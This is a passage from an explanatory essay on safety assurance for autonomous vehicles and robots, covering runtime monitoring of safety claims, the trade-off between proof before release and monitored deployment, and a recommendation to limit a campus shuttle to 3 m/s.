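Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far built only the design-time part of their framework, but they plan to extend it beyond design time. Monitors on the robot would check assumptions and update a confidence score for each claim, and a claim would reopen if its score fell below a threshold such as 0.95. For example, a logged stopping distance of 16 m would reopen the shuttle's braking claim. After a modification, the engineers would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and use cost estimates to decide which evidence to replace first.

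Some assumptions are hard to monitor. In 2005 the flight-data unit on a Boeing 777 near Perth restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart procedure assumed that at most one could be faulty. The autopilot then responded to essentially random data. Rushby thinks monitoring this assumption directly would not have been feasible, because the unit couldn't reliably tell which components were faulty. He suggests instead comparing software's behaviour in service with its behaviour in tests. Unusual behaviour may only mean that nobody tested the situation, so it's sometimes better to log it than to intervene.

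### How much evidence is enough

People who want more proof before release can point out that only proof covers every case in its model, and that AI has made proofs much cheaper. Developers pay for the extra proof work, and customers wait longer for the product. Once it is in service, passengers and bystanders bear the risk that the model is wrong.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* favours limiting what complex software can do while it runs. It presents this as a near-term route to certification for controllers that nobody can fully verify, but still calls for some confidence in the controllers themselves. Sifakis and Harel explain that developers are moving in this direction because they can't design a separate protection for every hazard, and one list for autonomous vehicles has 176 types. Passengers put up with the monitor's false alarms, and the remaining risk falls on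 anyone in a situation that the monitor misses or the fallback can't handle.

Supporters of monitored deployment argue that some evidence can't exist before release. Topcu and colleagues call this a chicken-or-egg dilemma, because developers need assurance to deploy at scale but can't complete it without doing so. They suggest that regulators could help resolve it by allowing calculated risks. Waymo's record supports this view, since only driving in service could show such a large reduction in injuries. But its recalls also show that unknown faults put people at risk who never agreed to take part, including children getting off school buses and road workers. Topcu and colleagues ask whether waiving makers' liability would weaken the pressure to build safe vehicles. The public would still bear the physical risk even if full liability returned the financial risk to makers.

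Waiting to deploy until the evidence exists protects people near the vehicle and makes most sense when a failure could do severe damage that nobody could contain. But it leaves other people exposed to dangers the new system would have reduced. Waymo's estimate of 55 serious crashes avoided gives an idea of how much harm waiting can allow.

The harm from delaying release depends on what the new system replaces. A robotaxi replaces a human driver, who may also hit people, but the campus shuttle mostly replaces walking, so delaying it does less harm. Its assessor should refuse to approve the shuttle at 10 m/s on the present evidence. A shuttle that never exceeds 3 m/s and stops for any solid object would be much easier to defend, because the safety argument would not depend on recognising pedestrians. Starting with two shuttles would limit the harm if the argument were wrong. At 3 m/s, a lap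 would take about 17 minutes, half as long as walking.
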